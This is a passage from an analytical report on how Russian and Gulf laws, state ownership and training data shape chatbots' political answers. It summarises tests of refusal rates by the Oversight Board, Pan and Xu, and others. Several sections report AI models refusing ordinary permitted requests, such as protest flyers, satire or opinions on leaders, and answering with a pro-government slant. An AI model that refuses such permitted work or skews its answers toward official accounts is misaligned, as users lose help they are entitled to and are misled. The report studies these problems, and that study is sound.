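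The principle guides officials when they write further rules, but it doesn't specify what a chatbot may answer. The condition has a much more specific effect, since a model that fails the check can't gain either status. A developer that doesn't apply has no duty under this law to pass it. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) likewise describes the check as voluntary, with access to state support and public contracts as the reward.

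Presidential Decree No. 809 of November 2022 lists the traditional values, which include life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, civic spirit, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, creative work, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples. The decree is also a security document. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* points out that the decree names the United States and other "unfriendly countries" as threats to these values.

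The decree has no rule for which value should prevail when two conflict. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot to write a petition for her mobilised son to come home from the war. One examiner could approve of the petition because it shows mercy and defends the family, while another could mark it down for undermining patriotism and service to the Fatherland. *Нейросеть, вы духовная? А историческую память уважаете?* (2026), a column on the regional news site Pskovskaya Lenta Novostey, asks how many points a model would earn for patriotism and what a wrong answer to "What is historical memory?" would look like.

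Argumenty Nedeli's *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр* (2026) reports that Yandex presented the government with a plan to score such answers using a national benchmark, a set of test tasks with reference answers. Examiners could compare a model's petition with an approved one. This would make the marking more consistent, but whoever wrote the reference answers would decide what patriotism requires. Yandex would also be helping to design a test for its own model.

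### Who would approve a model

In August the Ministry of Digital Development was writing the procedure with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and FSTEC, which oversees technical security and export controls. Under the plan Kuteynikov and Popovets describe, developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters. Accredited laboratories would then check how the model responds and whether testers can get round its filters. The ministry would have the last word on approval.

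On 27 November 2026, the ministry published a different procedure for consultation. According to Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026), the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test whether a model complies with the law and the "cultural context". The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission on digital development would make the decision.

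The institute is a state research body, although the ministry calls it an independent laboratory. The state also makes every later decision. The ministry plans a public register of approved models, but outsiders would also need the questions and test reports to find out whether another model had failed for criticising the government.

These rules were still drafts in early December, with a planned start on 1 March 2027. No model can hold either status before then.

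### False information and the army

Russia passed two laws against false news in March 2019. One introduced fines for knowingly spreading false information of public importance as if it were reliable, when this threatens lives, health, property or public order. The original fines ranged from 30,000 roubles for an individual to 1.5 million for a company. The other law lets the Prosecutor General's office have such material blocked without first going to court.

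Some of this is ordinary public protection. A chatbot that falsely reports a chemical leak could cause a panic, and a quick correction might prevent injuries. But prosecutors can have a page blocked before any judge considers whether it is false.

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia made it a crime to publicly spread knowingly false information about its armed forces. Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code allows up to 15 years in prison if the consequences are serious. A related offence, "discrediting" the armed forces, applies whether or not the statement is false.

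In December 2022, a Russian court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a livestream about the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. Prosecutors contrasted his account with the Defence Ministry's denial. They thus judged the accusation against an official truth supplied by the institution accused of the killings. Russia has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so it is bound by the three-part test, and shielding an army from criticism is not an aim the test permits.

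None of these offences mentions AI. If a chatbot gives one user an accurate account of Bucha in a private conversation, that probably doesn't count as spreading information publicly. The user takes a much greater risk by posting the answer. They could argue that they trusted the chatbot and didn't know the account was "false", but a court might consider the ministry's denial sufficient warning.

The company's position is less clear. Russian criminal law punishes only individuals, so managers or engineers would risk prosecution, while the company could be fined or blocked. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a chatbot that posts its answers publicly, as Grok does on X. A cautious developer has reason to refuse questions about the war even without knowing how a court would rule, because refusing would do it little harm by comparison.

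### How GigaChat and Alice AI answer

The two leading Russian chatbots, GigaChat and Alice AI, already avoid politics. In Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), Anna Ryzhova, who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda, says that they refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin. They won't say, for example, whether he is a good leader. Refusing to give an opinion could be a neutral policy if it applied to every politician, so the refusal to answer innocent questions is better evidence that Putin gets special protection.

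The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study that found high levels of hard censorship (outright refusals) in GigaChat and YandexGPT. Evidence on how they answer questions about the war in Ukraine is more limited. Ukraine Crisis Media Center reports that both models consistently evade questions about Bucha and the status of Crimea, but it doesn't identify the tests and has an interest in the conclusion.

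The speech offences, together with the companies' dependence on the state, are a plausible cause of these refusals. The new approval procedure can't have caused them, because it hasn't started. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that the leading developers all rely on state licences, contracts and goodwill, and that government-approved investors bought Yandex. In April 2026 a deputy digital development minister, Alexander Shoitov, said AI should have censorship mechanisms for questions and answers.

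According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center, former president Dmitry Medvedev and others have called Russian models too liberal, and nationalists complain that the models won't state categorically that the occupied regions are Russian. A benchmark with reference answers could increase this pressure. A model that now declines a question about Crimea might lose marks for doing so, which would give its developer a reason to train it to repeat the government's position.

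### Independence, security and ideology

The official reasons for the law are technological independence and the security of individuals, society and the state. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko wanted to encourage the use of Russian AI in "critically important fields", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). A tax office, for example, has good reason to avoid sending citizens' records to a server abroad or depending on a foreign company that could cut off its service.

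The rules on ownership and data storage at least partly address those risks, but the values check doesn't. A chatbot that writes a petition against the war is no more likely to leak tax records than one that refuses. Officials have given a different reason for shaping what models say. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said GigaChat and ChatGPT had "a different understanding of good and evil", as Varfolomeeva recalls in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (2026). Meduza reports that on 2 December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told political consultants that the state should act fast to put its favoured ideology into AI. He estimated that most Russian AI users depend on foreign models.

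Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, objects that the law ignores security despite its stated purpose. She also thinks it gives the government too much power, entrenches Sberbank and Yandex, and does almost nothing for citizens' privacy or their right to opt out of AI. Firm.One agrees that competition is a problem, since state support and reserved uses could strengthen companies that already dominate the market.

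The law contains no list of forbidden prompts, and it doesn't regulate the political answers of a chatbot whose developer seeks no status under it. Critics of censorship sometimes describe its likely effects as if they were already duties. Ukraine Crisis Media Center, for example, claims that the law programs AI to reject or distort information that contradicts state policy. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* warned in April that the state would effectively legalise AI censorship, but it concerned the broader March draft. The Atlantic Council more carefully predicts that developers will refuse more requests and adopt official terminology to be sure of approval.

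The number of people affected will depend largely on which uses the government reserves for approved models. If it reserves only state databases, most Russians can keep using other models, although the state has already made ChatGPT harder to reach without banning it. If it adds schools, a pupil who asks an AI about the war in class will get an answer only from a model the security agencies have approved.

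## Rumour, reputation and religion: the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have written few binding rules about AI, but both governments can influence what chatbots say. They can prosecute users and companies under broad speech laws, and state bodies control the developers of the best-known local models. Al-Khalifa's *FALQs*, a survey of Gulf AI rules up to late 2024, describes the UAE's AI charter and ethics guidelines as non-binding. Saudi Arabia had also relied mainly on principles and guidelines.

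### The UAE's law on rumours

The UAE's main online speech offences are in *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes*, which also covers hacking, fraud and blackmail, which are crimes almost everywhere. The law took effect in January 2022, and Chambers and Partners' *The Sovereign Digital Frontier* mentions a 2024 amendment. The penalties below are from the original text, and 100,000 dirhams is about $27,000.

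| Article | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Publishing material in order to mock or damage the reputation of the state, its institutions, founding leaders or public figures | Up to 5 years in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams |
| 28 | Offending a foreign country | At least 6 months, a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both |
| 37 | Offending Islam or insulting another recognised monotheistic religion | Prison, a fine of 250,000 to 1 million dirhams, or both; up to 7 years for the gravest forms |
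| 52 | Spreading false news, or reports that contradict official announcements | At least 1 year and at least 100,000 dirhams; double in a crisis |
| 53 | Failing to obey an order to remove illegal content | 300,000 to 1 million dirhams |
| 54 | Creating a bot to spread false data | Up to 2 years, a fine of 100,000 to 1 million dirhams, or both |

Article 52 covers false news and also rumours or reports "contrary to what has been announced officially". Suppose the health ministry announces that every hospital is open, and a resident posts a leaflet, drafted with a chatbot, that names four closed ones. The leaflet contradicts the announcement, and Article 52 does not allow truth as a defence. The minimum penalty also doubles if a post turns public opinion against an authority, which most protest leaflets aim to do. The English text leaves some doubt about whether a report must also be likely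 to disturb the public, but a judge could easily decide that a list of closed hospitals meets that test.

Article 25 doesn't mention falsehood at all. A satirical poem about a public figure breaks it if the writer meant to mock them.

Officials can also order the removal of "illegal content", which includes anything that would lower public confidence in how a government entity does its work. A company counts as a government entity if the state holds at least 25 per cent of its capital, so a complaint about a partly state-owned hospital chain could qualify. Recipients of an order have three working days to object to the authorities, who have a week to reply. If the authorities reject the objection or don't answer, the recipient has another week to appeal to a federal court. The court decides in private, and its ruling is final. Recipients must still obey the order in the meantime.

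The law doesn't mention chatbots. Most of its speech offences concern publishing or spreading content, so they don't easily apply to a private answer to one user. A user who posts the answer takes the clearest risk. Article 54 comes closest to covering developers, because the law's definition of an "electronic robot" includes almost any program that automates tasks. However, it applies only to people who intend to spread false data, so a hallucination alone shouldn't be an offence. Managers risk punishment if they knew of an offence and their neglect contributed to it. A foreign company with staff in Dubai therefore has a strong reason to make its chatbot refuse to answer.

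### "Preparation" and "storage" in Saudi Arabia

Article 6 of Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cybercrime Law forbids the "production, preparation, transmission, or storage" of material that harms public order, religious values or public morals, according to *Crackdown on popular Saudi influencers and creators with harsh sentence* (2024), a joint statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists and other rights groups. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals, about $800,000. The law arguably covers someone who asks a chatbot for a leaflet containing such material and saves it without showing anyone.

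The material also doesn't have to cause any harm. Saudi Gazette reported that when the Saudi media regulator referred six people to prosecutors for "inciting public opinion", it quoted the article as covering anything that "could harm public order". The three-part test would require a direct and immediate connection between the material and a specific threat.

Saudi officials have pursued people for ordinary political talk. In June 2026 the regulator referred a user to prosecutors under Article 6 for remarks about a "brotherly state" in an audio chat, according to ARY News' *Saudi Arabia launches legal action against social media user*. The same month, it said it had questioned 49 Saudis over their posts, after people complained online that a state-owned company preferred foreigners for senior jobs. The regulator cited public order and national security but didn't specify how the posts had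 threatened either, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Online posting on unemployment and disparity of income between foreigners and Saudis* (2026).

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Fresh Guidelines to Regulate Deepfakes* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should align their systems with the same law. The guidelines also recommend watermarks and a way for people to have their likeness removed from training data, which would protect the people depicted. It is much harder to know how to align an image generator with a ban on harming public order, and the simplest way is to refuse any political request.

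### Official approval for AI images

The UAE does have one rule aimed directly at AI output. In September 2025 its Media Council said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without prior official approval violated media standards, according to Aletihad's *UAE Media Council warns against misuse of AI in harmful content* (2025). The National Media Authority repeated the warning a year later, as reported by Ata, in *Using AI to create images of public figures?*

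A rule against fake recordings would protect public figures and viewers from deception. The UAE's warnings go further, because they mention no exception for images that nobody could mistake for real, such as a cartoon of a minister asleep in a hospital corridor. India's synthetic media rules don't cover a cartoon like that, but in the UAE someone who makes it with AI needs permission from the minister's own government.

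The UAE government's *Regulation of Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) sets the fines for breaking media standards. The fine for disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policies is up to 500,000 dirhams, compared with 100,000 for false news and 150,000 for content that promotes murder or rape. The highest fine, 1 million dirhams, is for disrespecting religion. The criminal law also punishes many of these acts, so the fines don't fully show how seriously the state takes each one. But a media company will worry more about criticism of the government than about mistakes. Under Article 19 of the 2021 law, anyone who manages a website or account that breaks the standards also risks up to a year in prison.

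### Real and fabricated videos of the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, which responded with missile and drone attacks across the Gulf. Fabricated videos were dangerous in those weeks because footage of a fake explosion can cause panic and draw ambulances away from people who need them. The UAE minister Noura Al Kaabi told a Dubai summit in September that the country had treated fake news as a security threat during the war, and warned that misinformation could become a weapon when combined with AI (Al Shouk, 2026, *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*).

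The arrests covered real footage and praise for a hostile state as well as fakes. In March the UAE's attorney-general ordered the arrest of ten people over videos that included real missile interceptions and AI-made explosions, according to Gulf News' *UAE arrests 10 for posting interception videos and fake AI clips*. He then ordered 25 more arrests. According to Aletihad's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026), some of these defendants had posted authentic footage of missiles, interceptions or damage, with commentary and sound effects that suggested an attack was under way. Others had posted AI-made scenes, or foreign footage with a false claim that it came from the UAE. The rest had praised a hostile state and its leaders. The attorney-general sent all 25 for expedited trial and described their conduct as misleading the public.

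A ban on showing air defences at work can be legitimate, because an enemy could learn from the footage. It could also be narrow, for example by applying only for a day after each interception. The attorney-general's other complaint, that the videos caused public anxiety, is a weak reason to suppress authentic footage, since accurate news of a missile attack is bound to worry people. Aletihad reported that he also told residents to get information only from official sources. A chatbot that followed this advice would answer questions about an attack by repeating the government's announcements.

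The outcomes are mostly unknown. Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026) counts at least 375 arrests in the UAE by 8 April but lists no sentences there. In Dubai, prosecutors charged a 60-year-old British tourist and 20 others over videos and posts about the attacks, and the wording of the charges closely matches Article 52. According to Middle East Eye's *British tourist faces Dubai prison sentence allegedly filming Iranian missiles*, the tourist had reportedly deleted his video as soon as he was asked to, and he faced two years in prison. His case has no reported verdict.

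Bahrain held a man in custody over a video, allegedly made with AI, that appeared to show a neighbourhood under bombardment and caused panic, Gulf Daily News reported. That prosecution is easy to defend if the allegations are true. But a Bahraini court also sentenced the photographer Sayed Baqer Al-Kamel to ten years after he reportedly posted a video of the aftermath of a real attack. The charges included promoting content that supported Iran and filming sensitive infrastructure, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Bahrain sentences photographer Sayed Baqer Al-Kamel to 10 years in prison* (2026).

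Kuwait prosecuted the comedian Bader Al-Hussainan and two other men over a video in which they wore military helmets and gave silly advice on how to stay safe. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Young blogger Bader Al-Hussainan sentenced to three years in prison* (2026) reports that a court gave them probation and a fine, but an appeal court sentenced all three to prison in June. Arab Times' *Two Kuwaitis Sentenced to 3 Years Imprisonment for Mocking Kuwait* (2026) puts the number at two. Although the video had nothing to do with AI, a chatbot could write a very similar sketch, and its developer now has a reason to make it refuse.

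Amnesty counts more than 1,000 war-related arrests across the Gulf but doesn't separate those over AI fabrications from those over authentic footage or opinion, so its total doesn't show how many involved deception. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), another joint statement, argues that blanket bans on filming and sharing fail every part of the three-part test. Bahrain and Kuwait have joined the treaty behind that test, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia haven't.

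Governments also put pressure on platforms. In March the UAE asked Meta to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts for reporting on regional conflicts and security. Meta found that the content didn't break its own rules but restricted the accounts anyway, according to Amnesty. An AI company with customers in the Gulf might respond to a similar request by quietly changing its chatbot's answers. The authorities also use AI themselves. Ali reports in *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* that, according to an official, AI helped them monitor posts targeting the UAE's reputation, which can include posts that are true.

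### Who controls ALLaM, Humain Chat and Falcon

ALLaM is a family of Arabic language models that began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency. In May 2025 the project passed to Humain, a new company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Some earlier versions used Meta's Llama 2, but Humain trained the 34-billion-parameter version from scratch. In August 2025 it launched Humain Chat, a chatbot based on this model, at first only in Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*.

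SDAIA has continued to work with Humain on ALLaM. SDAIA also writes the country's AI ethics principles and can audit organisations that adopt them, so the same agency helps to build and supervise the model.

Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025) describes as the Abu Dhabi government's research arm. Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher there, told Alomar in *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own* that AI sovereignty involves "visibility into and ownership over the entire stack", from data to deployment. A country may want this so that a foreign company can't cut off its service. But a government with that much control can also shape a model directly, so it has less need for a filing system like China's.

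Several European governments also back national models. If a minister told a developer to make its model protect the country's leader, an engineer in France could take the instruction to a newspaper. An engineer who did the same in the UAE could go to prison, because Article 22 of the 2021 law punishes people who pass on unauthorised information that would harm the government's reputation.

### Cultural fit and political control

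Humain says its model is "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage". More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine it, partly to ensure "alignment with Islamic values". This work seems to have been post-training. Humain's published description doesn't include how it chose these people or which answers they rejected. Its chief executive, Tarek Amine, spoke of technology rooted in "our language, our infrastructures and our values", according to L'Orient Today.

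Some of those values are simply what users want. A Muslim who asks about prayer times or inheritance needs a model that knows the religious rules, and a model can know them perfectly without protecting anyone in power. These invented examples separate the two:

| Request in Arabic | Cultural fit | Political control |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a letter to a governor | Uses the customary titles and greetings | Leaves out the writer's complaint |
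| A question about zakat, the alms Muslims must give | Explains the rules and where scholars disagree | Refuses to discuss how the state spends donations |
| A question in Gulf dialect about the ruler's economic plan | Understands the dialect | Reports only praise, or declines to discuss the ruler |

A tester could look for political control by asking a model, in the same dialect and with the same politeness, to criticise the local ruler and then a foreign one. If the model declines only the request about the local ruler, good manners probably don't explain the refusal. Refusals of both requests are harder to interpret, because the UAE also punishes people for offending foreign countries and the Saudi regulator has pursued a user for insulting a friendly country. The tester should therefore include leaders whom Gulf governments do not want to protect.

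Religion is harder to separate from politics, since Muslims disagree about religious practice and the state can take sides. Haidar Slim, a Lebanese pilgrim to Mecca, filmed himself reciting a Shia chant during the Hajj. A Saudi court sentenced him to five years under the cybercrime law for content that "undermines public order and religious values", according to Amnesty International. He served nearly three years before his release in March 2025. A chatbot that follows the court's view of "religious values" might refuse to explain the chant, even to a Shia user, while one that fits the culture of all its Muslim users would explain it and say who recites it.

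### The case against relying on English-language models

Supporters of Arabic models point out that the alternatives aren't neutral. The leading global models learn mostly from English text, so their assumptions about families, religion and politics may come mainly from English-speaking countries. These models also make plain mistakes. Alomar's example is *bas*, which can mean "only" in Egypt, "but" in the Levant and "enough" in the Gulf. A model that picks the wrong meaning can reverse the sense of a complaint. Nour Taher, who runs the Egyptian AI company Intella, says most global models fail on dialects because the labelled data they depend on doesn't exist for those dialects. Her company spent 18 months building its own dataset with native speakers.

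The people making this argument are mostly developers and investors who profit from Arabic AI, but the language problem they describe is real, and better data is a sensible answer to it. The problem doesn't justify political restrictions, because a model can learn to understand *bas* without avoiding criticism of a king.

Local data can also introduce bias. Nour Al Hassan, the founder of Arabic.ai, told Alomar that too much of the available Arabic data is "either scraped news or religious text". Where the state controls the press, scraped news will favour the government, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media. A developer could unintentionally replace an English-language bias with a pro-government one. Al Hassan wants to add everyday conversations, which would probably help with both problems, though people who fear prosecution may avoid politics in those too.

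The developers' accounts of ALLaM and Falcon describe how well the models handle Arabic, but not how the models answer questions about Gulf rulers. The claim that they censor politics is therefore an inference from ownership and law. It is a reasonable inference, since the governments that own them punish people who post criticism of their rulers. A refusal to answer wouldn't prove that the claim is true, because Western models also decline some requests about the Saudi crown prince.

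Falcon is easier to test independently than Humain Chat. The Technology Innovation Institute has released Falcon openly, so researchers abroad can run it themselves and ask it anything. Humain Chat launched only in Saudi Arabia, where Humain hosts it. To test whether it will criticise the king, a researcher in the country would have to type the request into a state-owned service, and preparing such material may be a crime there.

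## What tests of chatbots show

Researchers abroad can put the same political requests to most leading models without that risk, and several teams have done so and found that many models restrict political speech. It is much harder to show that law is the reason, because a test records a model's answers but not the decisions behind them.

### The Oversight Board's 14,000 requests

In July 2026, the Oversight Board reported the results of tests on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It compared five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

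Each model received seven requests about every target, each repeated five times. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target was doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The other two asked for theoretical justifications of violence against the target and for a satirical poem about such violence. Of the 14,000 requests in total, 476 failed for technical reasons and the rest produced a response.

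The Board sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address. It used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services rather than the chatbots' own apps, and switched off the services' extra filters. Evasive answers, including "satirical" poems that contained no criticism, counted as refusals. Software sorted the responses, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97 per cent of a separate sample.

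The average refusal rates for critical flyers and poems, 14 per cent for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones, hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
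| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused often in both groups, together averaging roughly 45 per cent in one and 66 per cent in the other. The last five models in the table account for about four-fifths of the overall gap. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests but treated both groups alike. Google's two models behaved quite differently even though the company faces the same laws with both, so a company-wide legal policy is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals.

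The gap between the two groups of places is probably not a coincidence. Four of the restrictive places had the four highest refusal rates, and Taiwan came fifth. Randomly splitting the ten places into two groups of five would produce a ranking at least this lopsided about once in 126 tries. But the restrictive places have more in common than their laws. Freedom House rates all five as not free, and English-language reports about them often mention arrests and danger. To separate the effect of the laws from these other factors, a tester would need to add a free country that still prosecutes people for insulting its king.

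Some of the results don't match countries' laws on criticizing their leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, although Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey, where it is punished. Llama 4 Maverick refused to write any against Xi Jinping or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. A possible explanation for the Taiwan refusals is that much of the writing about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China, which developers may have taught their models to treat as sensitive.

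Most models also refused the flyer more often than the poem. A flyer invites people to gather, and several refusals mentioned political activism or discord. Chinese censors also worry most about collective action, but an American developer could produce the same pattern just by training a model to be careful about anything that might lead to a confrontation.

### Opinions about governments and protests

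The gap in refusals disappeared when the Board asked for opinions, which the models declined to give 41 per cent of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. When requests involved violence, the models refused 94 per cent for permissive places and 92 per cent for restrictive ones.

When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones, mainly because of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, mainly because of Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models. Their answers about whether a government was doing a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups of places.

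Much of the advice against protesting concerned danger, although it looks like support for authoritarian rulers. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 133 (57 per cent) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12 per cent) for permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick often advised against protesting in countries whose governments it also said nobody should support.

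Every answer from DeepSeek's models that gave an opinion on protesting against the Chinese authorities opposed it. DeepSeek-R1's answers were favourable to China's leaders in the vast majority of cases, but to Turkey's in only 2 per cent. This is a preference for a particular government, since general caution about dangerous places would have applied to Turkey as well.

The Board acknowledges several limits. It used few prompts, all in English, and tested the underlying models rather than the apps most people use. It didn't vary the user's location, and it can't determine why any model refused. Meta funded the trust that pays for the Board, and one of the models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, was Meta's. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and the model's 30-point gap gives no sign of favourable treatment.

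Newer models have also replaced most of those in the test. By December 2026, Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI to GPT-6.2 and Google to Gemini 4. The results are good evidence of how widely used models behaved in March 2026, but finding out whether today's Claude will write a flyer against the Thai king requires a new test.

### Chinese and American models on Chinese politics

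Comparing models from different countries can provide more evidence about the developer's own government. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and English, except for Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

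In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in accuracy. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22 per cent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8 per cent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent.

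One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That could have been an ordinary hallucination. Another answer is harder to explain as an accident because it treated the official account as the only valid evidence. It questioned whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist on the grounds that no official information in China described him as one.

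Pan and Xu checked whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. If Chinese training data were the main cause, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese companies simply had weaker technology or different customers, their models should have done about as badly on 30 less sensitive topics, but the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on those topics.

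The timing is also consistent with regulation having increased refusals. Pan and Xu used a version of ChatGLM from before China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

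The best evidence for a legal cause is a report by the Cyberspace Administration of China, quoted by Pan and Xu, on a campaign of April to July 2025. In it, the regulator says that companies including 360 and DeepInsight improved their systems for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Together with the refusal tests in China's technical standard, this makes compliance the most likely reason for a large part of the gap. The size of the gap may have changed, since seven of the nine models date from 2023.

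DeepSeek-R1's political restrictions must be at least partly in the model's weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, describes research by Naseh and colleagues that found R1's political refusals persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. A filter in DeepSeek's app can't explain the smaller models' refusals, because those models don't use the app.

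Western and Russian models also treat subjects close to home differently. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. Models from all three groups refused to answer or left things out, mostly in ways tailored to the home audience of the company behind the model. A model rarely did both to a large extent, so a test that counts only refusals will miss some of the most restrictive models.

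### How The Future of Free Speech scores a chatbot

The Future of Free Speech (2025) ranks eight models by their "free-speech culture", based on their answers to 64 prompts and seven other factors: the model's openness and willingness to engage with different views, and the company's commitments to free expression, disclosures about training, terms of use, explanations of moderation decisions, and support for media literacy and other languages. xAI's Grok 4 came first, with a perfect score on the prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 came last.

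Because the score combines company documents with chatbot behaviour, a company could move up the ranking by publishing a clearer policy without changing its chatbot's answers. Another company's chatbot might write every leaflet that users request, yet the company could lose marks for secrecy about its training data. Documents and behaviour both matter, but the prompt results are a better guide to whether a chatbot will write a leaflet.

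Those results depend on the kind of writing requested. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to produce abstract arguments than social media posts on the same subjects. In the Oversight Board's study, models refused to write flyers more often than poems. In both studies, then, models were more cautious about text that a user might share publicly.

The prompts also don't measure accuracy. A model that writes a persuasive post for each side of an argument does well even if both posts contain false claims. Grok got a perfect score, but it gave false information about ballot deadlines in 2024 and has made unprompted remarks about "white genocide". A model that helps with controversial requests may still have opinions that its developer steered.

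The researchers used Alibaba's model through Google's cloud service, not Alibaba's own app. The model was still uniquely restrictive on sensitive subjects, so the refusals probably came from the model's weights.

China is at the bottom of the project's ranking of countries, and its models are at the bottom of this one. But eight models from three countries are too few to show how much effect a particular law has. The reliance on older laws that Calvet-Bademunt describes in connection with the October 2026 edition makes the comparison harder, because a researcher who compared chatbots only before and after a new AI law could miss the effect of an older one.

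### Slanted answers without an order

A government can influence a chatbot without any of these laws, by censoring text used to train it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), published before ChatGPT was released, compared software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese Wikipedia. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Baidu version labelled the headline negative, while the Wikipedia version and people labelled it positive.

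After finding Chinese state-media wording in a large training dataset, Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and asked for the rest. The models completed 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed ordinary phrases from the Chinese web. The models' developers don't publish their training data, but this result suggests that it included the phrases.

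The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants saw both answers in the same language and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance. The pattern also appeared with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT.

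Chinese-language text could favour the government for reasons unrelated to the state, such as ordinary patriotism. The experiment with Llama 2 helps test whether state material has its own effect, because the team could choose what the model learned from. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a version trained on additional Chinese web text both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 government-scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Training on the scripted articles affected answers in Chinese most, and it affected answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, more than those in Spanish or Russian.

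Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. This finding is a correlation. It also relies on language models to judge which answers were more favourable, with OpenAI's GPT-4o grading OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude Opus grading Anthropic's. The human ratings in the Chinese study make that reliance less worrying. The team's companion website reports a replication of the main tests of commercial models, using newer versions.

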